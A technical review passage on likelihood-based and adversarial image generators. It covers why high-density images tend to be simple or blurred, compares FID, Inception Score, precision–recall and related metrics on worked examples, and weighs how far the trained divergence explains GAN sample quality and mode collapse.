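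A model can assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to images of animals without generating house numbers more often. The biased coin described earlier, which lands heads nine times in ten, shows why. In 100 tosses, the sequence of all heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with 90 heads, so together they come up 13% of the time, while all heads comes up about 0.003% of the time.

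The typical set consists of the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average over the distribution's samples. For a long series of biased coin tosses, almost every sample falls in this set, but the most probable sequence does not. Continuous distributions behave similarly. If 3,072 pixel values are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from that point.

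Overgeneralisation is about the total probability that a model assigns to implausible outputs. A high density at one implausible image is weak evidence about that total, because there may be very few images like it.

To test whether a group of images is typical of a model, one can compare the group's average log-likelihood with that of the model's own samples. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* sets the tolerance so that 95% of groups of 50 generated images pass. The training images failed this test for every adversarial network in the study, and images of house numbers sometimes came closer to passing. Even the training data are therefore untypical of what these networks generate, which is a more serious failure than assigning higher likelihood to the wrong images.

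Individual photographs vary in density much more than the coin example suggests. Guth and colleagues trained a diffusion-like model with an explicit density on ImageNet64, a large collection of photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The log-probabilities of single images covered a wide range instead of clustering around one value. Sparse images had the highest log-probabilities, and densely textured ones had the lowest. An unusually high density therefore does not by itself show that an image is atypical.

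### Blurred images and cartoons

The images with the highest densities are often poor. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler to find high-density images. It runs a diffusion model normally down to a chosen noise level, then removes the remaining noise without the usual random perturbation at each step. Starting this second stage at a high noise level gave blank images. A moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and a low level gave blurred pictures.

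On ImageNet64, ordinary samples averaged 3.16 bits per dimension, while one set of high-density samples averaged −2.74 (negative because densities can exceed 1). With 12,288 pixel values per image, the density of the second set was about 2⁷²⁰⁰⁰ times higher, yet the ordinary sampler never returned such images in practice. Blurring real photographs of faces raised their likelihood every time, and stronger blur raised it more.

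Karczewski and colleagues explain these results by how many ways an image can vary locally. A clear sky allows far fewer small variations than gravel does. Suppose that half of the data are skies, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely versions, and half are gravel, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A perfect model gives each sky 2⁹⁰⁰ times the probability of each gravel image, yet it generates gravel half the time. Giving simple images a higher probability is therefore not an error in itself. Giving cartoons a high density is an error, because they do not occur in the data and a perfect model would give them almost no density, but this error has hardly any effect on the model's samples.

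An image's file size roughly measures its local variation, since simple images compress well. For the face model, the log-density had a 97% correlation with simplicity as measured by PNG compression. But most of the 1,344 images in this test were artificially blurred, which changes both quantities and probably strengthens the correlation. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) found a correlation of up to 84% in a later experiment with a larger model. They describe plausible images as lying in a middle range of densities, where higher density means less detail. Extremely low densities correspond to broken images, and extremely high ones to sketches or blurs.

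Complexity also explains the likelihoods of the house numbers better than an earlier account based on pixel variance. Nalisnick and colleagues had argued that SVHN images get higher likelihoods because their pixels have a lower variance than those of CIFAR-10. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this argument by adding very faint noise to the house numbers. The variance barely changed, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and remained well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10, but the likelihoods under Glow fell below those of the CIFAR-10 images. Faint noise is hard to compress, so this reversal would be expected if likelihood depends mainly on complexity.

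Results from other models also support this idea. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias toward simple images in rectified flows, close relatives of diffusion models. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) restored the expected order of likelihoods by disturbing images more strongly when they resembled the training data less. The method worked even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so the likelihood depended on the amount of noise rather than the image's content.

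Which images a model gives high density depends on more than its training data. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on only the CIFAR-10 image to which it had given the lowest density, a highly complex one. The retrained model still gave simpler test images higher densities and ranked the images in nearly the same order as the original, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training (1 means an identical order). The correlations were 0.94 and 0.96 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++, another autoregressive model. Before any training, Glow's ranking already had a correlation of 0.48 with its final ranking, whereas iGPT's had almost none. The ranking therefore comes partly from the network's design in some models and emerges during training in others, though Lu and colleagues leave the cause open.

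Their result also makes a finding by Guth and colleagues harder to interpret. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a dataset and obtained nearly identical log-probabilities. This agreement could mean that both networks had learned the data distribution, but it could also come partly from a shared bias.

Models differ in which images they assign high density. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) presents a model of ImageNet64 that gives its highest densities to images with sharp contours and its lowest to blurrier ones with regular geometric patterns. The paper shows only the most extreme test images and doesn't measure a correlation. The sharp contours at the high end are compatible with the sparse images that Guth and colleagues found at the high end of their ranking, since a plain object on a plain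 background has both. The low end is harder to reconcile, because Guth and colleagues found dense texture there.

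## How are implausible samples and missing variety measured?

A model's likelihood is a poor guide to its samples, so researchers usually compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. Comparing pixels directly works badly, as the nearest-image check on shifted photographs showed. Most measures therefore pass each image through a neural network trained for another task and compare the network's internal activations, called features.

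### Inception Score and FID

The Inception Score uses Inception, a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each generated image x, the classifier outputs a distribution over labels, p(y|x). Averaging this over all the generated images gives p(y), and the score is

IS = exp(average over generated images of KL(p(y|x) || p(y)))

The score is high when the classifier is nearly certain about each image and the images are spread evenly over the categories. Its maximum is the number of categories. The formula does not use real images, so a model that repeated one perfect picture per category would get the maximum.

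The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does use real images. It takes 2,048 features per image from a late layer of Inception and compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_PΣ_Q)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID, which treats both sets of features as bell curves, as a convenient stand-in for a Wasserstein-type distance. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation.

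This formula does not detect overgeneralisation when applied directly to the two-hump data. The maximum-likelihood curve N(0, 17) has the same mean and variance as the data, so its distance is exactly 0 despite its many samples in the gap. The narrow curve N(4, 1) produces almost no implausible samples, yet its distance is about 26. Image models are not fitted to Inception features, so their FIDs are not zero, but FID still measures only differences in means and covariances.

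### Precision and recall

A single number also cannot distinguish implausible samples from missing variety. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with real CIFAR-10 images, comparing a reference set of five of the ten classes with sets containing one to ten classes. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs, although the first lacked one of the reference classes and the second had an extra class.

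They proposed two numbers instead. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the data, and recall is the share of the data that the model can produce. In the simplest version,

precision = sum of Q(x) over all x with P(x) > 0

recall = sum of P(x) over all x with Q(x) > 0

One minus the precision is the share of impossible samples, which the forward KL penalises so lightly.

This version ignores how probable an output is. Bell curves are positive everywhere, so N(0, 17) and N(4, 1) both have a precision and recall of 1 on the two-hump data. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore define a whole curve, with one pair of values for each λ > 0:

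precision(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x))

recall(λ) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

As λ grows, precision(λ) approaches the simple precision, and as λ shrinks, recall(λ) approaches the simple recall. The two bell curves score differently at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 2, the precision is 0.56 for the broad curve and 1 for the narrow one. At λ = ½, the recall is 0.79 for the broad curve and 0.50 for the narrow one.

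### Ten clusters

Suppose the data consist of ten equally common clusters. One model spreads half of its samples evenly over all ten and the other half over ten clusters of implausible samples. A second model produces only five of the real clusters, equally often. To calculate FID, we place each cluster at a distance of 10 from the origin along its own feature axis and ignore the spread within clusters.

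| Measure | Perfect model | Ten clusters plus junk | Five clusters, no junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 10 | 3.2 or 10 | 5 |
| FID | 0 | 63 | 67 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The FIDs are almost equal, although the two models have opposite faults. The first model's Inception Score depends on how the classifier labels junk. If the classifier gives all ten labels equal probability for each piece of junk, the score is 3.2. If it confidently assigns the junk to the ten labels in equal numbers, the score is 10, the maximum.

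### The nearest-neighbour estimate

For real images, nobody knows where P is positive. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, estimate this region from samples:

1. Draw 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.
2. Convert each image to features with VGG-16, another image classifier.
3. Around each real image, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its third-nearest neighbour among the real images.
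4. Count the share of generated images that lie inside at least one ball. This is the precision.
5. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way, and count the share of real images inside at least one. This is the recall.

In the ten-cluster example, the balls around real images cover the ten real clusters. If the junk is far enough from those clusters, it falls outside the balls, and the first model has a precision of about 0.5.

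Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on versions of StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. One version produced good faces with limited variety, while another produced varied faces that were nearly all broken. Their FIDs were almost the same, but the second version had much lower precision. The original estimator of Sajjadi and colleagues, which sorts features into 20 clusters and compares how many real and generated images fall into each, gave both versions essentially perfect scores.

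The nearest-neighbour method estimates only the two ends of the precision–recall curve. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) estimates the whole curve by treating the task as classifying images as real or generated, and derives limits on the estimation error.

### Published scores

An early comparison fits Huszár's prediction that maximum likelihood favours coverage. Sajjadi and colleagues evaluated seven types of GAN and a variational autoencoder, with 100 settings for each model, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The autoencoders generally had lower precision than the GANs, higher recall, or both. But they are an imperfect test of maximum likelihood, because they maximise a lower bound on the likelihood and assume simple output noise.

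Later results on CIFAR-10 look quite different. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) used features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, and also asked people whether individual images were real or generated. The human error rate is the share of images that people classified wrongly, so a low rate means the generated images were easy to spot.

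| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow | Normalizing flow | 0.87 | 0.01 | 9% |
| NVAE | Variational autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.27 | 13% |
| StyleGAN2-ada | Adversarial | 0.71 | 0.51 | 39% |
| StyleGAN-XL | Adversarial | 0.72 | 0.55 | 40% |
| LSGM-ODE | Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.74 | 44% |
| Real test images | – | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |

ResFlow, which learns by maximum likelihood, produced the images that people found easiest to recognise as fake. Taken literally, though, these scores would mean that its images are realistic but have almost no variety. Two related scores suggest an explanation. Only 5% of the balls around real images contain any ResFlow image, but each ResFlow image lies in about twice as many of these balls as a real test image does. ResFlow's images therefore seem to crowd into a small region of feature space that a few large balls cover.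 The balls around ResFlow's images are then small and contain few real images, so the recall of 0.01 is weak evidence that ResFlow omits 99% of the data. A variational autoencoder trained on faces shows the same pattern. It had the highest precision of the nine face models, yet people made the fewest errors when telling its images from real ones.

On ImageNet, the scores depend heavily on the measurement settings. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists published precision and recall of 0.87 and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, 0.78 and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, and 0.83 and 0.57 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026), which used DINOv2 features and balls that reach only the nearest neighbour, reports 0.08 and 0.18 for StyleGAN-XL, 0.26 and 0.35 for DiT-XL/2, and 0.26 and 0.38 for the autoregressive model VAR-d30. DiT-XL/2 has higher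 precision and recall than StyleGAN-XL in both comparisons, so these results do not show the expected trade-off. They do not settle whether it exists, because DiT's samples were generated with guidance, which moves images towards more typical or better-matching ones during sampling, so the scores do not describe the distribution that training alone produced.

### Training a classifier on generated images

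Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, tested whether generated images could replace real ones for training a classifier. They had a model generate a labelled copy of the ImageNet training set, trained a classifier on it, and measured the classifier's accuracy on real photographs. Training on real images gave 73.1% accuracy. Images from VQ-VAE-2, a likelihood-based model that combines an autoencoder with an autoregressive prior, gave 54.8%, and images from BigGAN-deep gave 42.7%. FID ranked the two models in the opposite order, at 38.1 for VQ-VAE-2 and 11.8 for BigGAN-deep.

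The adversarial network apparently missed much of the variety within categories. The classifier trained on its images recognised none of the real photographs in four categories, including hot-air balloons. When Ravuri and Vinyals restricted BigGAN-deep's noise z to a narrow range, its Inception Score rose to 339, above the 332 of real images, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 5.1%.

On CIFAR-10, however, PixelCNN, a likelihood-based autoregressive model, gave an accuracy of 64.0%, lower than the 71.9% and 76.4% from two adversarial networks. Real images gave 92.6%.

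The classification accuracy score also largely fails to detect junk. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a model that mixes correct samples with noise unlike any real image can still train a good classifier, because the real test images contain none of that noise. If the ten clusters above were ten classes, the model with 50% junk could reach nearly 100% accuracy, while the clean model with five clusters could reach only 50%. VQ-VAE-2's better score is therefore evidence about variety, but only weak evidence about how many of its images are implausible.

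### Features and human judgement

Inception's features reflect its training to sort objects into ImageNet categories. Stein and colleagues found that the parts of face photographs that most affected FID were mostly outside the face. FID can also penalise differences that people hardly notice. Ravuri and Vinyals compressed real photographs with VQ-VAE-2 and reconstructed them almost perfectly, but the reconstructions had an FID of 8.7, worse than the 7.4 of one set of BigGAN-deep samples. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* adds that resizing methods and JPEG compression affect the score, and that degrading the images can occasionally improve it.

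Stein and colleagues compared such measures with 207,000 judgements of images from 41 models, made by more than 1,000 people. None of the existing measures agreed closely with these judgements. Diffusion models produced the most convincing images on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had better FIDs. Computing the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 instead of Inception removed most of this disagreement, but precision remained an unreliable guide to realism.

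What FID measures also varies with the dataset. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with one diffusion model at eight different numbers of sampling steps. On the face dataset CelebA-HQ, precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID, and recall for almost none. On ImageNet, recall accounted for 95% and precision for 69%. These percentages are rough because they come from only eight settings per dataset. More steps generally improved an automated image-quality score, but FID got worse on ImageNet and two other varied datasets. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports the same worsening of FID when stronger guidance improves individual images.

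### Outliers, gaps and sample size

In the nearest-neighbour estimate, an unusual real image far from all others gets a very large ball, and any implausible sample inside it counts as realistic. Gaps in the data can cause the same error even without outliers. Vashist and colleagues placed five real points at the corners of a pentagon, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. Neighbouring corners are 1.18 apart, so every nearest-neighbour ball contains the centre, and a generated point there counts as realistic although no real data lie near it. With five more generated points around the outside, precision and recall were both 1 and the Fréchet distance was 0.

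Precision also depends on the number of neighbours. For one image model, it rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when Vashist and colleagues used the third-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest, and to 0.99 with the fiftieth. Real ImageNet images compared with other real images had a precision of only 0.51 with the nearest neighbour, so a score of 0.26 at that setting does not mean that 74% of the samples are implausible. FID depends on the number of samples. A set of 10,000 real images scored 4.13 against the full training set, while 50,000 scored 0.85. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real validation images, and some recent generators have lower FIDs than that.

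Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of measures on artificial distributions with known faults. In one test, which resembles the two-hump example, the data have two modes and the model is one wide component covering both. All six measures of fidelity (the counterparts of precision) responded in the right direction, but only two came close enough to the extreme values the test required. All six measures of diversity (the counterparts of recall) failed. The difficulty is partly conceptual, because it is debatable whether a model covers the data well if it reaches everything but rarely produces the most common outputs. Every measure also failed the tests of sample size. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms.

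Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with average distances, called Chamfer distances. They measure fidelity by the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and coverage by the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one, so lower is better for both. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92), but DiT-XL/2 is clearly better in fidelity (58.0 against 76.2) and coverage (53.9 against 62.6). When the researchers added increasing noise to real photographs, the Chamfer distances rose steadily while the nearest-neighbour precision stayed at 1.00. The comparison set contained the undamaged originals, so the noisy images could easily stay inside the balls. Chamfer distances still depend on the chosen features, and an average distance does not measure what share of samples is implausible.

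### Evidence of overgeneralisation

Showing that a model overgeneralises requires a measure of implausible samples, and neither the Inception Score nor FID is enough on its own. Recall and classification accuracy scores mainly detect missing variety. Low precision can support the claim if real images score much higher with the same features, number of neighbours and sample size, and if the model's samples are drawn without guidance or truncation. High precision does not refute the claim, as ResFlow shows.

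Human judgement is more direct. Asking people to mark specific errors, such as extra fingers, measures implausibility better than asking whether an image is fake, since a faint artefact can give away an otherwise plausible picture. With artificial data whose rules are known, like the images of shapes that Aithal and colleagues used, a researcher can count the samples that break the rules.

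## Does the choice of divergence explain why adversarial samples look better?

In the tests on CIFAR-10 described above, people found images from adversarial networks much harder to recognise as fake than images from a normalizing flow or a variational autoencoder. Researchers had noticed a similar difference years earlier, and many attributed it to the divergence each method minimises. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, which penalises implausible samples only lightly, while the original adversarial objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Huszár gave a theoretical argument for this explanation in 2015. Goodfellow, who had once believed it, argued against it in the 2016 tutorial.

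### Huszár's model of perceived quality

Huszár assumed that an image looks worse the more it surprises the viewer, and measured surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability that the viewer gives to the image. If experience has taught the viewer the true distribution, this probability is P(x), and the average surprise of the model's samples is

−Σ Q(x) log P(x)

Average surprise, −Σ Q(x) log P(x), is the maximum-likelihood objective, −Σ P(x) log Q(x), with P and Q exchanged. Minimising it alone would make the model repeat the single most probable image, which for photographs may be a blank or a blur. Huszár therefore added a reward for variety, the entropy −Σ Q(x) log Q(x). Subtracting this entropy from the average surprise gives Σ Q log Q − Σ Q log P, the reverse KL, KL(Q||P).

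Only the first of these terms comes from the model of perception. Someone looking at one picture can't tell that the generative model lacks variety, so the entropy term reflects a separate goal for that model.

The argument also assumes a viewer who knows the data but not the model. In the earlier example, the data are A or B with equal probability, one model produces an impossible C in 20% of its samples, and another produces only A. A viewer who knows only the data can tell that C is generated, but has no way to tell that the second model's samples are. A judge who also knows how often each model produces each outcome can compare P(x) with Q(x). If real and generated outcomes are shown equally often, this judge can identify the source correctly 60% of the time with the first model and 75% with the second. The reverse KL therefore suits casual viewing better than a test by a judge who knows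 the model.

### A divergence between the forward and reverse KL

The reverse KL is impractical to minimise directly, so Huszár proposed a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence with a weight π between 0 and 1. Let M = πP + (1 − π)Q. Then

JS_π(P, Q) = π KL(P||M) + (1 − π) KL(Q||M)

With π = ½ this is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. As π approaches 0, M approaches Q and the whole expression shrinks to zero, so one divides by π to see what remains:

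JS_π/π = KL(P||M) + ((1 − π)/π) KL(Q||M)

As π approaches 0, the first term tends to KL(P||Q). In the second term, M differs from Q by π(P − Q), and a KL divergence between two nearly equal distributions is proportional to the square of their difference. KL(Q||M) is therefore of order π², so the second term still vanishes after division by π. For small π, minimising JS_π is nearly the same as maximum likelihood.

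Exchanging P and Q while replacing π by 1 − π leaves the divergence unchanged, so JS_π/(1 − π) tends to the reverse KL as π approaches 1. The paper states that JS_{1−π}(P, Q)/(1 − π) is close to KL(Q||P) for small π, but the divisor should be π, because the printed expression tends to zero.

Adversarial training can approximate JS_π by changing only the discriminator's mix of examples, so that a share π is real and the rest are generated. The best discriminator is then πP/(πP + (1 − π)Q), and the value of its objective is JS_π plus a constant. A second error in the paper is its claim that real examples are over-represented when π is below ½. They are under-represented, because the paper defines π as the share of real examples. Someone who followed the claim to approach the reverse KL would move towards maximum likelihood instead.

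The table gives the generalised divergence for the two faulty models above, divided by π or 1 − π, whichever is smaller.

| Share of real examples | Adds C in 20% of samples | Omits B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 (forward KL) | 0.22 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 (ordinary Jensen–Shannon) | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Limit at 1 (reverse KL) | infinite | 0.69 |

The model without impossible samples has the lower divergence only when π is well above ½. At ½, the model that adds C still has the lower divergence, partly because the other model has the larger fault of missing half of the data. Even at 0.99, the penalty for impossible samples is finite. Training at that setting would also give the discriminator only one generated image for every 99 real ones, and Huszár had not investigated whether such training converges.

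### Fits to simple data

Huszár claimed that the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves more like the reverse KL than the forward KL when the model is too simple. Theis and colleagues found support for this when they fitted a single round Gaussian to two-dimensional data from a mixture of Gaussians. The maximum-likelihood fit spread over regions without data, while the Jensen–Shannon fit settled on one mode and missed the rest of the data. The Jensen–Shannon search reached this result from random starting points and even from the maximum-likelihood solution.

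Other simple fits gave different results. In *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016) fitted one bell curve to a mixture of two, and their Jensen–Shannon fit covered both. In a similar test in *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) found that the best standard deviation for Jensen–Shannon was 1.75, between 1.83 for the forward KL and 1.63 for the reverse KL.

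The distance between the modes can explain such disagreement. For the two-hump data with centres at −4 and 4, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is slightly lower for the broad curve N(0, 17), at 0.20, than for the narrow curve N(4, 1), at 0.22. With centres at −8 and 8, it rises to 0.36 for the corresponding broad curve but stays at 0.22 for a narrow curve on one hump. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, so omitting a distant mode raises it no more than omitting a near one. Whether a curve on one mode gives the lower value therefore depends on the data as well as on the divergence.

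Theis and colleagues minimised the divergence directly, using the known density of their artificial data. They warned that adversarial networks can optimise something very different in practice.

### Goodfellow's two objections

Goodfellow gave two reasons for abandoning the earlier view that the choice of divergence explains why adversarial samples look better. First, adversarial networks trained to minimise the forward KL still produced sharp images and generated few modes. Second, adversarial networks often generate fewer modes than the generator has the capacity for, whereas the reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent without filling the gaps between them.

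The first objection is more direct because it is based on an experiment that changes the divergence but keeps adversarial training. It draws on work by Nowozin and colleagues, who extended adversarial training to a family of divergences.

### Adversarial training for any f-divergence

An f-divergence has the form

D_f(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also belongs to the family.

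Estimating D_f seems to require the density ratio, but a convex function lies above all of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope t can be written as tu − f*(t), where f*(t) is the largest value that tu − f(u) takes for any u. Therefore f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t) for every t. One can choose a different slope T(x) for each output, and multiplying by Q(x) and summing gives

D_f(P, Q) ≥ average of T(x) over real data − average of f*(T(x)) over model samples

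We can estimate the right-hand side from samples alone, so a discriminator network can represent T and be trained to raise the bound while the generator is trained to lower it. The bound equals the divergence when T(x) = f′(P(x)/Q(x)).

For the forward KL, f*(t) = exp(t − 1) and the best T is 1 + log(P/Q). With this T, the first average is 1 + KL(P||Q) and the second is 1 (if Q is positive wherever P is), so their difference is the forward KL.

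Nowozin and colleagues trained the same image generator on 168,103 photographs of classrooms with three objectives: the original adversarial one, the forward KL, and the squared Hellinger distance (another f-divergence). They judged the samples "equally realistic" and printed 16 from each model. The comparison was informal and did not measure how much of the photographs' variety the samples missed.

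### What the forward-KL networks may have minimised

A further difficulty is that the main text doesn't specify which generator update produced the classroom images. Besides the update that follows from the bound, Nowozin and colleagues described an alternative, modelled on the non-saturating loss, in which the generator raises the average of T over its own samples. They found the alternative useful for several divergences and argued that it keeps the same stationary point.

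Shannon and colleagues later showed that the alternative update changes the divergence. For the forward KL, the best T is 1 + log(P/Q), and its average over the model's samples is

Σ Q(x) [1 + log(P(x)/Q(x))] = 1 − KL(Q||P)

Raising this average lowers the reverse KL. This also holds when the discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step, because the term left out of the gradient is the derivative of ΣQ, which is zero since ΣQ is always 1. A network trained with the alternative update and labelled "forward KL" would therefore have minimised the reverse KL. If the classroom images came from such a network, Goodfellow's first objection loses its main evidence. If they came from a network trained with the original update, the objection stands, though it rests on a few images judged by eye.

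Shannon and colleagues found more generally that the density ratio determines the best discriminator whichever divergence is used to train it, so the generator can be trained with a different divergence from the discriminator. The usual non-saturating GAN is one example. Its generator approximately minimises a softened reverse KL, which again offers a reason why the samples are realistic but limited in variety. This differs from the usual explanation in 2015, which relied on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

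### Maximum likelihood through a discriminator

An adversarial network can follow the gradient of the forward KL without the alternative update if its generator uses the cost −P(x)/Q(x) described earlier. *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (Goodfellow, 2014) derives this cost and shows that no choice of discriminator makes the minimax cost log(1 − D) give the same gradient, so maximum likelihood requires changing the original game.

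This gradient can be very noisy. Suppose that only one in 1,000 samples from an untrained generator resembles the data. P/Q is about 1,000 for those samples and almost zero for the others. About 88% of 128-sample batches then contain no useful sample, and when one does appear, it dominates the update. A failure to learn with this loss would therefore be weak evidence about the forward KL itself.

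Goodfellow also found that, for models with a density, replacing the fixed noise in noise-contrastive estimation with a copy of the current model after every step makes the expected gradient half the maximum-likelihood gradient. Training a model with a classifier that separates real from generated samples is therefore compatible with maximum likelihood, so the use of a classifier cannot by itself explain why adversarial samples look different.

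### Changing only the generator's objective

Poole and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to separate the divergence from the rest of adversarial training. They kept the standard discriminator, used it to estimate the ratio r = P(x)/Q(x), and trained generators of identical design on CIFAR-10 to minimise the average of f(r) for various functions f. Generators trained with the functions they considered most mode-seeking over-represented green and brown images and missed some classes. Those trained with functions they considered mode-covering, including the forward KL, produced more varied colours and classes, and their samples looked no worse. The strongly mode-seeking functions did not give exceptionally good samples.

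Mode-covering training brought back variety without bringing back implausible samples. Taken at face value, this supports Goodfellow, since the divergence would explain missing variety but not realism. However, Shannon and colleagues point out that the method matches the value of a divergence but not its gradient. Q appears twice in Σ Q f(P/Q), as the weight and inside the ratio, and the method differentiates only the weight.

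For the forward KL, this omission changes the direction of learning. With r held fixed, the generator's loss for a sample is r log r, which rises with r once r exceeds 1/e ≈ 0.37. The generator therefore moves away from outputs that are more common in the data than in its samples, whereas the correct loss, −r, would move it towards them. The experiment shows that the generator's objective can change variety without visibly changing quality, but it did not train a generator on the forward KL. For the reverse KL, the method happens to give the correct gradient.

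### Mode collapse

Goodfellow's second objection concerns mode collapse, in which a trained generator produces only a small part of the variety in the data. Generators rarely map every z to the same output, but partial collapse is common and typically produces many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog.

Suppose the data consist of ten equally common, well-separated clusters, and the generator can produce any number of them perfectly. The table gives the divergences, in nats, when the generator produces only some of the clusters, in equal shares.

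| Clusters produced | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Softened reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| 5 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 9 | infinite | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three divergences are lowest when the generator produces all ten clusters, so none of them explains why a generator with enough capacity would stop at one. Goodfellow's point is correct for a generator that reaches the minimum. But the softened reverse KL falls by only 0.02 when the tenth cluster is added, a difference that noise in training could easily hide. The divergence may therefore contribute to the loss of rarer modes even though losing them increases it.

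Goodfellow attributes mode collapse to the training procedure. In theory, the generator minimises the highest value the discriminator can reach, so each change in the generator should take the discriminator's best response into account. In practice, the generator takes a step against the current discriminator. For a fixed discriminator, the best strategy is to map every z to the one output the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that output, and the generator moves to another. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, a network described in the tutorial moved from mode to mode and never covered them all at once.

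The generator's solution depends on the order of optimisation. Minimising over the generator after maximising over the discriminator, min_g max_D V, yields the data distribution. In max_D min_g V, the generator chooses its output after the discriminator is fixed, so it places all its samples at a single point. Alternating gradient steps do not clearly favour either order.

Unrolled GANs provide evidence for this explanation. They compute several future steps of the discriminator and pass the generator's gradient back through them, so the generator's update partly accounts for how the discriminator will respond. Training a discriminator to its optimum takes tens of thousands of steps, but unrolling ten or fewer noticeably reduced the number of missing modes, and on the mixture of Gaussians the generator covered them all. Unrolling doesn't change the underlying game, so the improvement suggests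 that the training procedure was causing the missing modes. At the time of the tutorial, nobody had applied the method to a dataset as large as ImageNet.

Another remedy is to give the discriminator minibatch features, which let it compare each image with others in the same batch and detect samples that are unusually similar. An ordinary discriminator evaluates one image at a time, so it cannot detect when a generator keeps producing the same realistic picture of a dog.

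### Counting distinct images

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a generator can produce. Their test uses the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. If a generator produces N images equally often, the probability of a duplicate among s samples is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which reaches one half when s is roughly the square root of N. Exact duplicates don't occur in continuous data, so Arora and Zhang used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

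A batch of about 400 samples from either of two adversarial networks trained on celebrity faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that each network could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, compared with 200,000 in the dataset. A third network, which also learned to map images back to latent values, needed about 1,000 samples to reach the same chance, which suggests roughly a million distinct faces. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with class labels produced duplicates within about 50 samples for cars and frogs, and within 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The nearest training images were clearly different from the duplicates, so the networks had not just memorised their data.

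The estimate can be too low when a generator produces a few images much more often than others. If one image made up 10% of the output and the rest were endlessly varied, 20 samples would contain that image at least twice 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang accept this because such repetition would itself be a failure. More importantly for the present question, they could not apply the test to a variational autoencoder because its faces were too blurred to compare. The results therefore show that these adversarial networks lacked variety, but not that maximum likelihood would have provided more.

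Adversarial networks can produce implausible samples. In one network trained on bedrooms, 43 of 900 samples, or about 5%, showed the same corrupted noise pattern.

### A discriminator of limited power

The divergences discussed so far assume that the discriminator can represent any function. Earlier theory summarised by Arora and Zhang shows that if the discriminator is limited to size n, a generator can come within ε of the best possible value of the objective while producing only on the order of n log n/ε² distinct images. A small discriminator cannot distinguish such a collection from the full distribution. This collapse can happen even when optimisation works well, because the missing images barely affect the objective.

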